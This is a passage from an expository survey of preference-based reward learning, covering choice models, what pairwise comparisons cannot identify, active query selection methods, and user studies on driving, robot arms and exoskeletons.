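Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The speeding car starts on a clear road, so V(start) is 0, and ends up unable to avoid a crash, so V(end) is −100. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The swerving car could do no better than a scrape, so V(start) is −5 and its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, it predicts that a person will almost certainly choose the swerve.

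When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret measures how good the decision was, regardless of luck. A winning lottery ticket brings a high reward, but buying it was still a poor decision if tickets lose money on average.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people on a crowdsourcing site and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. They scored each model's predictions of those answers using a loss, where lower is better. Guessing had a loss of 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which is roughly equivalent to giving the choices people made a 50%, 54% and 57% chance. Regret fitted better than summed reward, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

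The difference between the regret and summed-reward models mattered most when there were few answers. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The group had collected some of the pairs only to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, that model did worse than a van moving at random.

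This is good evidence about how people choose on a small grid when they know the reward, but weaker evidence about how passengers choose, since they may not know what perfect driving would look like. Regret also takes more computing, because the program must estimate the best possible driving under every reward function it considers.

People's answers also depend on what researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery task and tried to move people towards one model or the other. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect, though each group had only nine people. In another experiment, the researchers taught people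 to add up rewards in one game and then tested them in another. The training worked, but their answers still fitted summed reward less well than untrained people's answers fitted regret.

Newer work tries to keep the benefits of regret with weaker assumptions. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which people consider what is likely to follow a clip but need to understand only how the policy they are judging behaves, not how a perfect policy would. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to training language models.

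If people judge regret, programs built on summed reward should work worse than they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) attributes their success to what they learn, which is roughly how far each action falls short of the best one available. The best action in every state scores 0 and the rest score less, so a policy trained on these scores as if they were rewards still picks the best actions. It may even learn faster, because each score immediately shows whether the action was good. This explanation holds only if the scores have the right zero point, which comparisons may not reveal.

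### What comparisons cannot identify

Even unlimited answers can leave several reward functions equally plausible. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that this is a problem only if those functions would lead to different results when used.

The zero point is the best-known case. Adding a constant to every trajectory's reward makes no difference, so the mini-golf researchers could safely set one trajectory's reward to zero. Adding a constant to the reward at every step, however, can change which policy is best. Suppose a car loses a point for each second until it passes the lorry. If the program adds two points per second, every two-second clip gains four points, so the predicted answers stay the same. But the car now earns a point for each second it stays behind the lorry, so its best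 policy is never to overtake. Knox and colleagues proved that when runs can end at different times, comparisons of equal-length clips by summed reward cannot rule out such a shift.

In the 2023 simulations, a policy would circle forever if the learned scores gave a loop a positive total reward. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the task ends, with zero reward for the extra steps. Making every run the same length also avoids it. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge clips by summed reward. The resulting answers fitted the summed-reward model better but produced comparatively poor reward functions, possibly because of the same problem with loops.

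Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward uncertain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling every reward has the same effect as making the person more consistent, so strong preferences can't be distinguished from careful answers. The scale doesn't change which policy is best unless an engineer later adds a separate penalty, such as a fuel cost, whose weight relative to the learned reward depends on that scale.

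Mistakes can supply information that perfect answers lack. Suppose that waiting behind the lorry is worth 0, and that overtaking now goes well half the time and is worth -10 the other half. Someone who judges outcomes without error will always rank a good overtake above waiting, and waiting above a bad overtake. The ranking is the same whether a good overtake is worth 9 or 11, but overtaking now is better than waiting on average only if it is worth 11. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, how often they do so indicates how far apart the values are. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the program models those mistakes.

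Other ambiguities are harmless. A program could add a bonus for each metre towards the destination and an equal penalty for each metre away from it. Over complete runs with the same start and finish, these bonuses and penalties add up to the same total, so comparing those runs cannot detect them. Skalse and colleagues call this potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are best. Ambiguity matters more in situations that none of the trajectories contain, because the comparisons provide no information about them. A reward learned from an ordinary car may score the swaying of a trailer arbitrarily, which limits how far an engineer can reuse it.

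Some gaps come from the choice of questions. Both questions in the three-driver example traded equal amounts of progress and clearance, so the answers depended only on the difference between the two weights. A driver with weights of 1.9 on progress and 1.1 on clearance would have answered with the same probabilities as the hurried driver, whose weights were 0.9 and 0.1. But the hurried driver would usually give up two units of clearance for one of progress, and the other driver usually would not. Asking about that trade would help distinguish them.

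## Choosing which two trajectories to show

The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and most pairs of lane changes yield far less. The program learns almost nothing if one lane change ends in a crash, because nearly every passenger will pick the other, or if the two look alike, because the passenger's choice will be almost random.

Active query selection aims to reduce the number of uninformative answers. After each answer, the program scores many possible queries against its current posterior and shows the person the one with the highest score. Ideally, it would plan the whole series of queries in advance, but that problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general way to solve it. Programs therefore plan only one query ahead. They differ mainly in how they score queries and where they get the trajectories.

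### Building a query from steering and throttle

Sadigh and colleagues built each query from scratch instead of picking two recorded drives. Their query has four parts: a starting state, the actions of the other vehicles, and two sequences of controls for the passenger's car. A model of the car's dynamics turns the controls into movement, one step at a time:

next state = f(current state, the car's controls, the other vehicles' actions)

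Both trajectories start in the same state and meet the same traffic, so any difference between them comes from how the car drives. If a lane change lasts five seconds and the car sets its steering and acceleration ten times a second, it takes 200 numbers to specify the controls for both trajectories. An optimiser nudges these numbers, along with the starting state and the traffic, to raise the query's score. Every candidate trajectory is computed from its controls using the car's dynamics, so the car could physically perform it.

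The optimiser could change the traffic as well as the driving, which was useful because the learned reward depends strongly on which situations the comparisons cover. If a passenger has only compared drives on empty roads, their choices don't show how much space they want between their car and others.

### Volume removal

The 2017 method scores a query by estimating how much of the posterior an answer would remove. Before the program rescales the candidates' probabilities in Bayes' rule, they add up to less than 1, and the difference is the volume that the answer removed.

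The program does not know which answer it will get, so it plans for the less useful one. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the problem as

maximise min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

where P(A | w) is the chance that a person with weights w prefers trajectory A, and E is the average over the posterior. In practice the program averages over a sample of weights, 1,000 of them in the 2018 experiments. With the Bradley–Terry model the two averages add up to 1, so the score can never exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the program considers the two answers equally likely.

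Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on how much worse this one-step-ahead approach can do than the best possible strategy, which plans every later query for every possible answer. If the program asks ln(1/ε) times as many queries as that strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. Removing 95% as much therefore takes at most about three times as many queries, since ln 20 is 3.0. The proof depends on diminishing returns, or submodularity, which here means that the more queries the program has already asked, the less volume any given query can be expected to remove.

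The bound holds only if people answer as the choice model predicts, the program's sample of weights represents the posterior accurately, and the optimiser finds the best query every time. The optimiser may miss the best query because the score has many local peaks where it can get stuck.

In simulated driving, the method approached the correct reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries and methods that chose queries without synthesising them. The simulations measured progress by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and the true ones. An alignment of 1 means the two sets of weights have the same proportions, and 0 means they are unrelated. Sadigh and colleagues then tested the method with real people, whose driving preferences were very similar, according to Bıyık and Sadigh.

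Bıyık and Sadigh tested the 2017 synthesis method on five simulated tasks, and it learned poorly on two of them, Lunar Lander and a robot that tosses an object into a basket. They suspected that the optimiser had got stuck at local maxima. Synthesis is also hard to use outside a simulator, because the optimiser can choose any controls, and these could include dangerous ones.

### Two identical trajectories

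In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues found a more basic problem with volume removal, which is that it can give the highest possible score to a query from which the program can learn nothing. Suppose the program shows the passenger the same lane change twice. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a probability of 50% whatever the weights, so both averages in the formula equal 0.5, the maximum.

Volume removal can select a pair of identical trajectories because it counts any fall in total probability, even if every candidate falls equally. An answer to such a pair halves the probability of the hurried, the balanced and the cautious driver alike. This removes half the volume, but rescaling returns the three probabilities to their previous values. The convergence bound doesn't rule out this failure, because a program that showed identical pairs forever would satisfy it without learning anything.

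Researchers had nevertheless reported good results with volume removal for two years. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to a weak optimiser, which tends to stop at a local peak before it reaches a pair of identical trajectories. A query at a local peak can be informative.

Pairs that are similar but not identical also cause trouble. In one of their examples, a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference. Speeds of 3 and 7 would divide the range at the same point and be much easier to compare.

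Whether the proof applies to the original driving method depends on a detail of the choice model. Bıyık and Sadigh, who follow that method, describe two versions. One is the Bradley–Terry formula. The other is a shortcut that they use to speed up the sampling of weights:

P(A | w) ≈ min(1, e^(R(A) − R(B)))

Under the shortcut, an answer counts against a candidate reward only if that candidate scores the rejected trajectory higher, and it counts more heavily the larger the difference. For two identical trajectories the difference in reward is 0 and e⁰ is 1, so neither answer removes any volume. If the program uses the shortcut to score queries as well as to sample weights, an identical pair scores 0 and becomes the worst possible query instead of the best. The 2019 proof therefore covers the 2017 method only if that method scores its queries with the logistic formula.

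### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which other fields had long used to choose questions. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(w) = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

Three equally likely drivers have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the program knew which driver it had, the entropy would be 0. The information gain of a query is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

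gain = H(w) − Σ P(q) H(w | q)

where q is the answer, either A or B. Computing this directly means working out a new posterior for every possible answer to every query. Bayes' rule offers a way round, because it makes two ratios equal:

P(w | q) / P(w) = P(q | w) / P(q)

The ratio on the left shows how much the answer changes the probability of the weights, and its average logarithm is the information gain. Replacing it with the ratio on the right gives

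gain = Σ P(w) P(q | w) log₂ [P(q | w) / P(q)], summed over all weights and both answers

This needs only the choice model and the current posterior. Splitting the logarithm in two gives the form that is easiest to interpret:

gain = H(q) − E[H(q | w)]

H(q) is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. E[H(q | w)] is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the candidates. A good query therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the person can give confidently.

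Volume removal with the logistic formula in effect uses only H(q), because for a two-way question its score and H(q) both depend only on the average probability of each answer, and both are highest when that average is 50%. The subtracted term rules out a pair of identical trajectories, where the program's prediction and the person's choice are equally uncertain and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

In the three-driver example, the first query offered 2 more units of progress for 2 fewer units of clearance. Before any answer, the program gives A a probability of 0.5, so H(q) is 1 bit. The hurried and cautious drivers would each pick their favourite 83% of the time, an uncertainty of 0.65 bits, and the balanced driver would pick either option with equal probability, an uncertainty of 1 bit. The average is 0.77 bits, so the gain is 0.23 bits. Calculating the drop in entropy over the three drivers gives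 the same result, because either answer would lower it from 1.58 bits to 1.35.

The table below scores that query and four others for the same three drivers, all before any answer.

| What A offers compared with B | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, shortcut | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 more progress, 1 less clearance | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 bits |
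| 2 more progress, 2 less clearance | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 bits |
| 5 more progress, 5 less clearance | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 bits |
| 10 more progress, 20 less clearance | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.90 bits |

Logistic volume removal can't distinguish between the top four queries and ranks the most informative one last. In that query, the hurried driver would almost certainly pick A and the other two would almost certainly pick B, so one answer nearly settles whether the passenger is hurried. Volume removal scores this query lower because A has a probability of only about a third. The even trades can never be as informative, because the balanced driver stays indifferent however large they get, which limits their information gain to two thirds of a bit.

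Choosing queries by information gain takes about as much computation as choosing them by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues give it a similar guarantee: a program that looks one step ahead gains at least 1 − ε times as much information as the best sequence of queries if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many. But their proof relies on a 1978 theorem about choosing a fixed set of items, and the program chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the guarantee supports the method less strongly than it first appears to.

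Information gain and volume removal were compared on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. For each task, a simulated labeller answered questions based on 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Both rules chose from the same 500,000 pairs of trajectories. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. The labeller also made fewer mistakes with it, especially on the early questions. Volume removal led to more mistakes than random queries did.

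Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal, because a pair of identical trajectories no longer gets the top score, but information gain still performed better. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a longer paper from 2020, reports the same advantage for information gain on the same four tasks.

The simulated labeller made mistakes in exactly the way that information gain assumes, so the program always predicted correctly which questions would be easy. This gave information gain an advantage. In a harder test, Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 real people 15 questions chosen by each rule, in both the driving and the tossing simulations. Each person then saw the best trajectory under each of the two learned rewards. On average, they significantly preferred the trajectory from the reward learned through information gain, and they had also found that rule's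 questions easier.

### When to stop asking

Measuring each query's information gain in bits also gives the program a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's gain. The penalty might reflect how long an answer takes or how hard the two trajectories are to tell apart. The program stops when every available query's penalty exceeds its information gain.

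Suppose a question is worth asking only if it gains more than 0.1 bits of information. At the start, a question about trading 2 units of progress for 2 of clearance would exceed that threshold by 0.13 bits, but one about trading 1 for 1 would gain only 0.07 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a program that looks only one question ahead will not stop too soon. Several answers together never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone, so if no single question is informative enough to be worth asking, no series of questions is either. In simulations with 100 random users per task, the stopping rule stopped close to the best point. The engineer still has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of a user's time.

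A program can also ask fewer questions if it starts from demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues build this into their APReL library, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains why the demonstrations should come first. The program can use a demonstration to choose later queries, but it can't control what a demonstration will contain, so queries asked beforehand might only establish what the demonstration would have shown anyway.

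### Asking in batches

The person has to wait while the computer synthesises each query. In the 2018 experiments, the 2017 method took an average of 79 seconds to produce each driving query. At that rate, 150 queries would take more than three hours of computing, plus the time spent watching and answering. Participants in a 2019 study by Palan and colleagues, which also synthesised its queries, complained about the speed.

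Bıyık and Sadigh saved time by choosing ten queries at once. The program samples weights from the posterior, scores a large pool of queries, shows ten of them and updates the posterior only after all ten answers. Several people can also share a batch if they have similar preferences. But the program can't use the earlier answers in a batch to choose the later queries.

Taking the ten highest-scoring queries works badly because they tend to be near copies of each other, so once the person has answered one, answers to the other nine provide little new information. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore kept the 200 highest-scoring queries and tried three ways of picking ten varied ones from them. All three compare queries by how the features differ between each query's two trajectories.

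- **Medoids.** The program sorts the 200 queries into ten clusters and takes the most central query from each.
- **Boundary medoids.** It does the same, but only with queries on the outer edge of the set, which tend to be further apart.
- **Successive elimination.** It finds the two most similar queries, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

| Task | Seconds per query, one at a time | Seconds per query, successive elimination |
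|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tossing an object into a basket | 149.3 | 3.9 |

Batches cut the time by a factor of 14 to 46. Only part of the speedup comes from batching, because the one-at-a-time method searched the continuous space of controls, while the batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs generated in advance. Bıyık and Sadigh argue that choosing single queries from the same pool would still be slower than batching, since the program would have to sample new weights after every answer.

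On the abstract control problem, which allowed the cleanest comparison of the methods, asking one query at a time needed the fewest answers. Successive elimination came next on average, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and the plain top ten. Random queries did worst. Batching also weakens the bound on volume removal by a factor of ten, because the proof rests on the pessimistic assumption that nine of the ten queries in each batch remove nothing.

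Ten people then answered 150 queries that successive elimination had chosen. About 70 answers were enough for the simulated car to steer safely and sensibly at a fixed speed, and about 100 gave a reasonable result for tossing. Eight of the ten had similar driving preferences. Of the other two, one would rather collide than leave the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The study shows that people can teach the car this way, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how many extra answers they had to give because the queries were chosen in batches.

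The 2018 methods treat variety and informativeness in separate steps. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, combined the two and replaced volume removal with information gain. Checking every batch was out of the question, since there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten queries from 200. They used a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items. With its settings at their simplest, the probability of a batch of two queries is proportional to

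g₁² g₂² (1 − s²)

where g₁ and g₂ are the information gains of the two queries and s is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated queries to 1 for identical ones. Suppose two queries would each gain 0.6 bits but have a similarity of 0.95. Their score is 0.013. Replacing one of them with a query that gains only 0.4 bits but has a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the score to 0.055, so the less informative but more varied pair wins.

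For larger batches, the determinant of a matrix replaces this formula. Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard, so the program builds the batch one query at a time, always adding the query that raises the determinant most. Bıyık and colleagues report that this method learned better than the earlier batch methods.

A preprint of the approach, *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), still used volume removal. It proved the same bound as in 2018, which holds because each batch begins with the query expected to remove the most volume. It chose how much weight to give variety by running the method on 100 simulated reward functions, then tested the method on 100 others. An engineer could set the weight the same way before involving people.

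### Learning how to drive instead of exact weights

Generating a pool in advance also gives the designer control over what people see. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used a pool of 7,000 driving queries, built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. Every trajectory was the best one under some reward function, and the researchers had thrown out reward functions that encouraged crashes. People therefore compared sensible ways of driving rather than arbitrary steering movements.

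Partly because volume removal produced near-identical pairs of trajectories, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer proposed searching for two sets of reward weights that are both likely but differ greatly. A planner then finds the best trajectory for each set, and the person compares the two trajectories.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith went further and asked how much a mistake would cost. Their rule, maximum-regret selection, also starts with two candidate sets of weights and the best trajectory under each. Regret here means the reward that a passenger would lose if the car drove for the wrong candidate. In its simplest form, with trajectory 1 best under weights w₁ and trajectory 2 best under w₂, it is

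regret = [R₁(1) − R₁(2)] + [R₂(2) − R₂(1)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards under the two sets of weights. The program looks for the two candidates with the highest regret and shows the person their trajectories.

Suppose the car can make only three lane changes. The quick one is best for the hurried driver and has 4 units of progress and no clearance. The medium one is best for the balanced driver and has 3 units of progress and 2 of clearance. The wide one is best for the cautious driver and has no progress and 4 units of clearance. The regret is 1.2 for confusing the hurried driver with the balanced one, 2.0 for confusing the balanced driver with the cautious one, and 6.4 for confusing the hurried driver with the cautious one. The last regret is the largest, so the program would show the quick and wide lane changes.

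A fourth candidate could be a slightly less hurried driver, with weights of 0.8 on progress and 0.2 on clearance. The quick lane change is best for this driver as well, so confusing this driver with the more hurried one has a regret of zero, and the rule never chooses a query to tell them apart. Information gain still assigns some value to a query that separates them, even though the car would drive the same way for both.

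Tucker and colleagues had a similar aim but used Thompson sampling, which draws reward functions at random from the posterior and acts as if they were correct. As the posterior narrows, the person sees more trajectories that are likely to be best. According to Bıyık and colleagues, Thompson sampling and the regret rule both need fewer answers than information gain when the goal is to find the best trajectory rather than to learn the reward function.

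APReL, a Python library released in 2021, lets researchers try all these rules on the same task. It works with any simulator built to the widely used OpenAI Gym standard. The researcher supplies a function that turns a trajectory into features, then chooses a model of how people answer and one of five selection rules: volume removal, disagreement, information gain, regret or Thompson sampling. Researchers can have people choose between two or more trajectories, compare a pair with "about equal" as an allowed answer, or give a full ranking. APReL picks trajectories from a fixed set instead of synthesising them, so the disagreement and regret rules don't need a separate planning run for every candidate. In the 2021 version, the reward had to be a weighted sum of features.

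The choice between information gain and regret depends on how the engineer will use the answers. If the car only has to change lanes on one kind of road, choosing questions by regret avoids those whose answers wouldn't affect how it drives there. But two passengers who want the same lane change in an ordinary car may want different ones when the car is towing a trailer. If the earlier questions didn't distinguish between their preferences, the engineer would have to collect more comparisons.

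## Putting the questions to real people

A simulated labeller answers every question from one fixed reward function, and its mistakes usually follow the same formula that the learning program assumes. A person may see no difference between two lane changes, press the wrong key, lose concentration after twenty minutes, or decide halfway through that clearance matters more than they first thought.

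### Hard questions

When Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in 2019, they asked participants after each question to rate on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and to say whether they could tell the two trajectories apart. The study included the driving and tossing simulations and a real Fetch arm, which 12 people watched. Each session mixed the two rules' questions in random order, and nobody knew which rule had chosen which question.

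People found the information-gain questions easier with the real arm too. In driving and tossing, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart than information gain did. The choice model had predicted this difficulty from the small gap in reward between the two trajectories, so people behaved much like the simulated labeller in this respect.

A question can also be hard because the two trajectories differ in several ways at once. Bıyık and colleagues proposed a penalty for such questions, to go with their rule for when to stop asking:

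penalty = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

Here ε is a fixed cost per question, and the differences are absolute values. If two lane changes differ by 5 units of clearance and 1 of progress, the penalty is ε − 4. If they differ by 5 units of each, it is ε. They tried the penalty only in simulation. One drawback is that it favors pairs that differ in clearance alone, which are easy to judge but give little information about how much progress the passenger would give up for more clearance.

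Participants in this study also had help that ordinary users might not get. Before the first question, they ranked the features, described in plain language, which was meant to encourage consistent answers. Someone who has never thought about how a robot should reach for a plate may answer less consistently.

### Starting from a demonstration

Palan and colleagues designed a system called DemPref, which starts with a demonstration and refines the result with comparisons. The program assumes that people demonstrate imperfectly but tend towards high rewards:

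P(demonstration | w) ∝ e^(β w · x)

where x lists the demonstration's features and β is higher for a more skilled demonstrator. Weights that give the demonstration a high reward become more probable, and the answers then update those probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Fifteen people used DemPref to teach a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. They gave one demonstration through a keyboard and answered 15 questions. They also taught the arm by inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations and no questions. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers because the two methods had learned about equally well from them in simulation. Each person then watched the arm perform three times with each learned reward, in a layout different from the one used for teaching.

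Participants significantly preferred DemPref, both for the behaviour it produced and as a way to teach. After learning from demonstrations alone, the arm often did not try to reach the goal, because the program had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one test layout. Although many people struggled with the keyboard, participants did not rate DemPref significantly easier to use. Each comparison question took about 45 seconds to generate, and one participant found it hard to work out what the questions meant.

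This study shows that adding questions to a demonstration works better than relying on demonstrations alone. No group answered questions without demonstrating first, so the evidence that the opening demonstration helps comes from simulation. In simulation, the program learned as much from one demonstration followed by ten questions as it did from 30 questions alone in driving, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with the arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one for the arm, probably because good demonstrations are harder to produce on it.

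In the simulations in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, using a demonstration before the questions was consistently but only slightly better than adding it afterwards. The simulated demonstration was the best trajectory available, which a person at a keyboard would rarely match.

### Preferences that change during the session

People may not know what they want until they see the consequences. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, asked 31 people to set traffic rules for a simulated transport robot in a factory. Participants drew roads, areas to avoid and reduced-speed zones on a map, making 10 to 38 rules each. The program then showed them up to 20 pairs of routes, listing each route's travel time and the rules it broke.

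The program gave each route a cost in seconds:

cost = travel time + w · φ

where φ counts the stretches of the route that each rule affects and w holds the weights of the rules. Suppose a route that obeys every rule takes 60 seconds, and one that speeds through a slow zone takes 45. A person who picks the faster route must value that part of the slow zone at 15 seconds or less. If the same person later refuses to break the rule to save 8 seconds, its value lies between 8 and 15. This model has no allowance for mistakes, so a single slip can rule out the correct weights for good.

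All but one participant accepted at least one route that departed from their original rules, and on average people chose the alternative in 44% of the questions. At the start, their rules made the robot's trips take 1.81 times as long as trips without rules. By the end, the trips took 1.55 times as long, a reduction of 14%. Participants who had drawn more rules tended to accept more alternatives. The ten who had used the system before changed their rules less than the newcomers did, which suggests that people were learning how much their rules slowed the robot.

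The 14% is a saving in travel time, and the study's design favoured such savings. The program began by treating every rule as strict, so answers could only loosen the rules. It picked the trips where an alternative was expected to save the most time, and it showed people the times. Looser rules also made the robot's routes less predictable, which people working nearby might dislike. The study shows that people revise their stated wishes when they see the alternatives, but it doesn't show that they would be happier with the new rules after a month of working beside the robot.

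### What only the wearer can feel

An engineer can watch two recordings of a walking robot and say which shows the better walk, and *POLAR* (2022) describes tuning a two-legged robot this way. But only the wearer of an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, can feel whether it is comfortable, so nobody else can label the data. Instruments may not help either. The Atalante exoskeleton, meant for people who cannot walk, moves the wearer's legs with 12 motors, so the energy the wearer uses is a poor measure of comfort.

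In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) asked three people to walk in the Atalante exoskeleton with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. The wearers had trouble remembering more than two trials at once, so they only had to say whether each walk was better or worse than the one before. After 20 trials, each person walked with the step lengths that the program scored highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the predicted order. The chance of this with random rankings was 1 in 216, but the three step lengths had been chosen to differ widely in predicted comfort.

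A later version handled six gait settings, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, made the search manageable by considering a few gaits at a time:

1. The program draws a random line through the best gait so far in the space of possible settings.
2. It samples one plausible reward function from the posterior.
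3. It picks the gait with the highest sampled reward, either on the line or among gaits that have already received feedback.
4. The wearer tries that gait and compares it with the previous one.

*ROIAL* (2020) aimed to map an exoskeleton wearer's preferences across the whole range of gaits. Wearers labelled each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and could also compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" meant the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it. The program avoided gaits that it predicted would get that label. This precaution matters more when people are wearing the machine than when they are watching a video.

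In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a lighter device that helps the hips while the wearer does most of the walking. The program learned six numbers that describe when and how hard the device pushes.

| Study | Wearers | Settings learned | Trials or choices | Result of the final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
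| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 1 | 20 trials | All three blind rankings matched the prediction |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | Learned gait beat random gaits in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| *ROIAL* | 3 | 4 | 30 trials, plus 10 for checking | Most predicted labels were within one level |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 20 choices | Wearers preferred the learned setting 90.7% of the time |

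These results show that 20 to 30 trials can be enough to find settings a wearer prefers to random ones. Beating a random gait is a weak test, however, and none of these checks compared the learned setting with one chosen by an experienced technician. All the wearers were able-bodied, and people with paralysis may want different settings on Atalante, as Tucker and colleagues acknowledge.

Wearers also disagreed with each other. In the 2020 study, one person liked gaits that tipped the body forward dynamically, while another preferred to keep the weight closer to the supporting foot. In *ROIAL*, step duration and sideways pelvis tilt seemed to matter most to the two experienced wearers, and forward tilt to the newcomer. With three people, this could be chance, but it may mean that a newcomer's preferences shift with practice.

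Walking with the hip exoskeleton on the settings learned for comfort used about 15% less energy than walking without it, but only two or three people took part in those tests.

### Fatigue

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured the burden of answering on ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. They then conveyed how fast it should move, how often it should announce its actions and how far away it should stay. Each person used three methods, in varying order:

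- A questionnaire, on which they picked a level for each setting, took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- Open comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds.
- Comparing every pair of configurations would have taken 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped people after 30 minutes, when they had done about 41.

Participants reported a much lower workload with open comments than with comparisons on every scale of a standard questionnaire. One person who did the comparisons first was so tired afterwards that it affected their ratings of the next method.

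Few robots need to ask about every pair. At this study's pace of about 44 seconds per answer, 15 well-chosen questions would take about 11 minutes. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active query selection asks too much of people with severe impairments, but they did not test it. Their results make a stronger case against comparisons when a robot has a few settings with everyday names, such as how much distance it keeps. The case is weaker for settings few people could describe, such as the torque curve they want at the hip.

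Other researchers limit in advance how much they ask of participants. *CRED* (2026), which designs both the surroundings and the trajectories for each question, asked only six questions per task and limited how many methods each person tried. Participants found its questions easier and less mentally demanding. Liu and colleagues gave wearers a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's session under two hours.

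The number of questions grows quickly when preferences depend on the situation. Liu and colleagues repeated their 20 choices at each of three walking speeds. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), participants evaluated 101 patterns of ankle assistance at each of three speeds.

### Other ways to answer

**Ranking several options.** Picking the best of three trajectories provides at most 1.6 bits of information, while ranking all three provides up to 2.6. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, the program learned as much from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five. But the simulations did not account for the difficulty of keeping three trajectories in mind. Ranking may suit short clips shown side by side, but it suits exoskeletons poorly because wearers must remember how each walk felt.

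A slider between two trajectories lets a person show how strongly they prefer one, which can convey more than one bit if they use it consistently. *ROIAL* used a coarser scale of four labels, which wearers applied to one gait at a time, and their labels were noisy. Labelling a gait consistently requires remembering all the earlier ones, while a comparison involves only two. The researchers stopped at four labels because more would have been harder to use and less reliable. With a slider, people would have less to remember, but the same position could still mean different things to different people.

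A passenger who picks a lane change and adds "because it left more room" tells the program which feature mattered. Open comments can do this too. Shankar and colleagues used a language model to turn comments into rules for the robot, and occupational therapists judged the results safe and faithful to what people had said. The program can also name the feature. Each participant in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) answered questions under four conditions. In some, the ten questions for each task followed an explanation of what the robot still needed to learn. Such an explanation addresses the complaint from the DemPref participant who couldn't tell what the questions were about, though it might also lead people to judge that feature alone.

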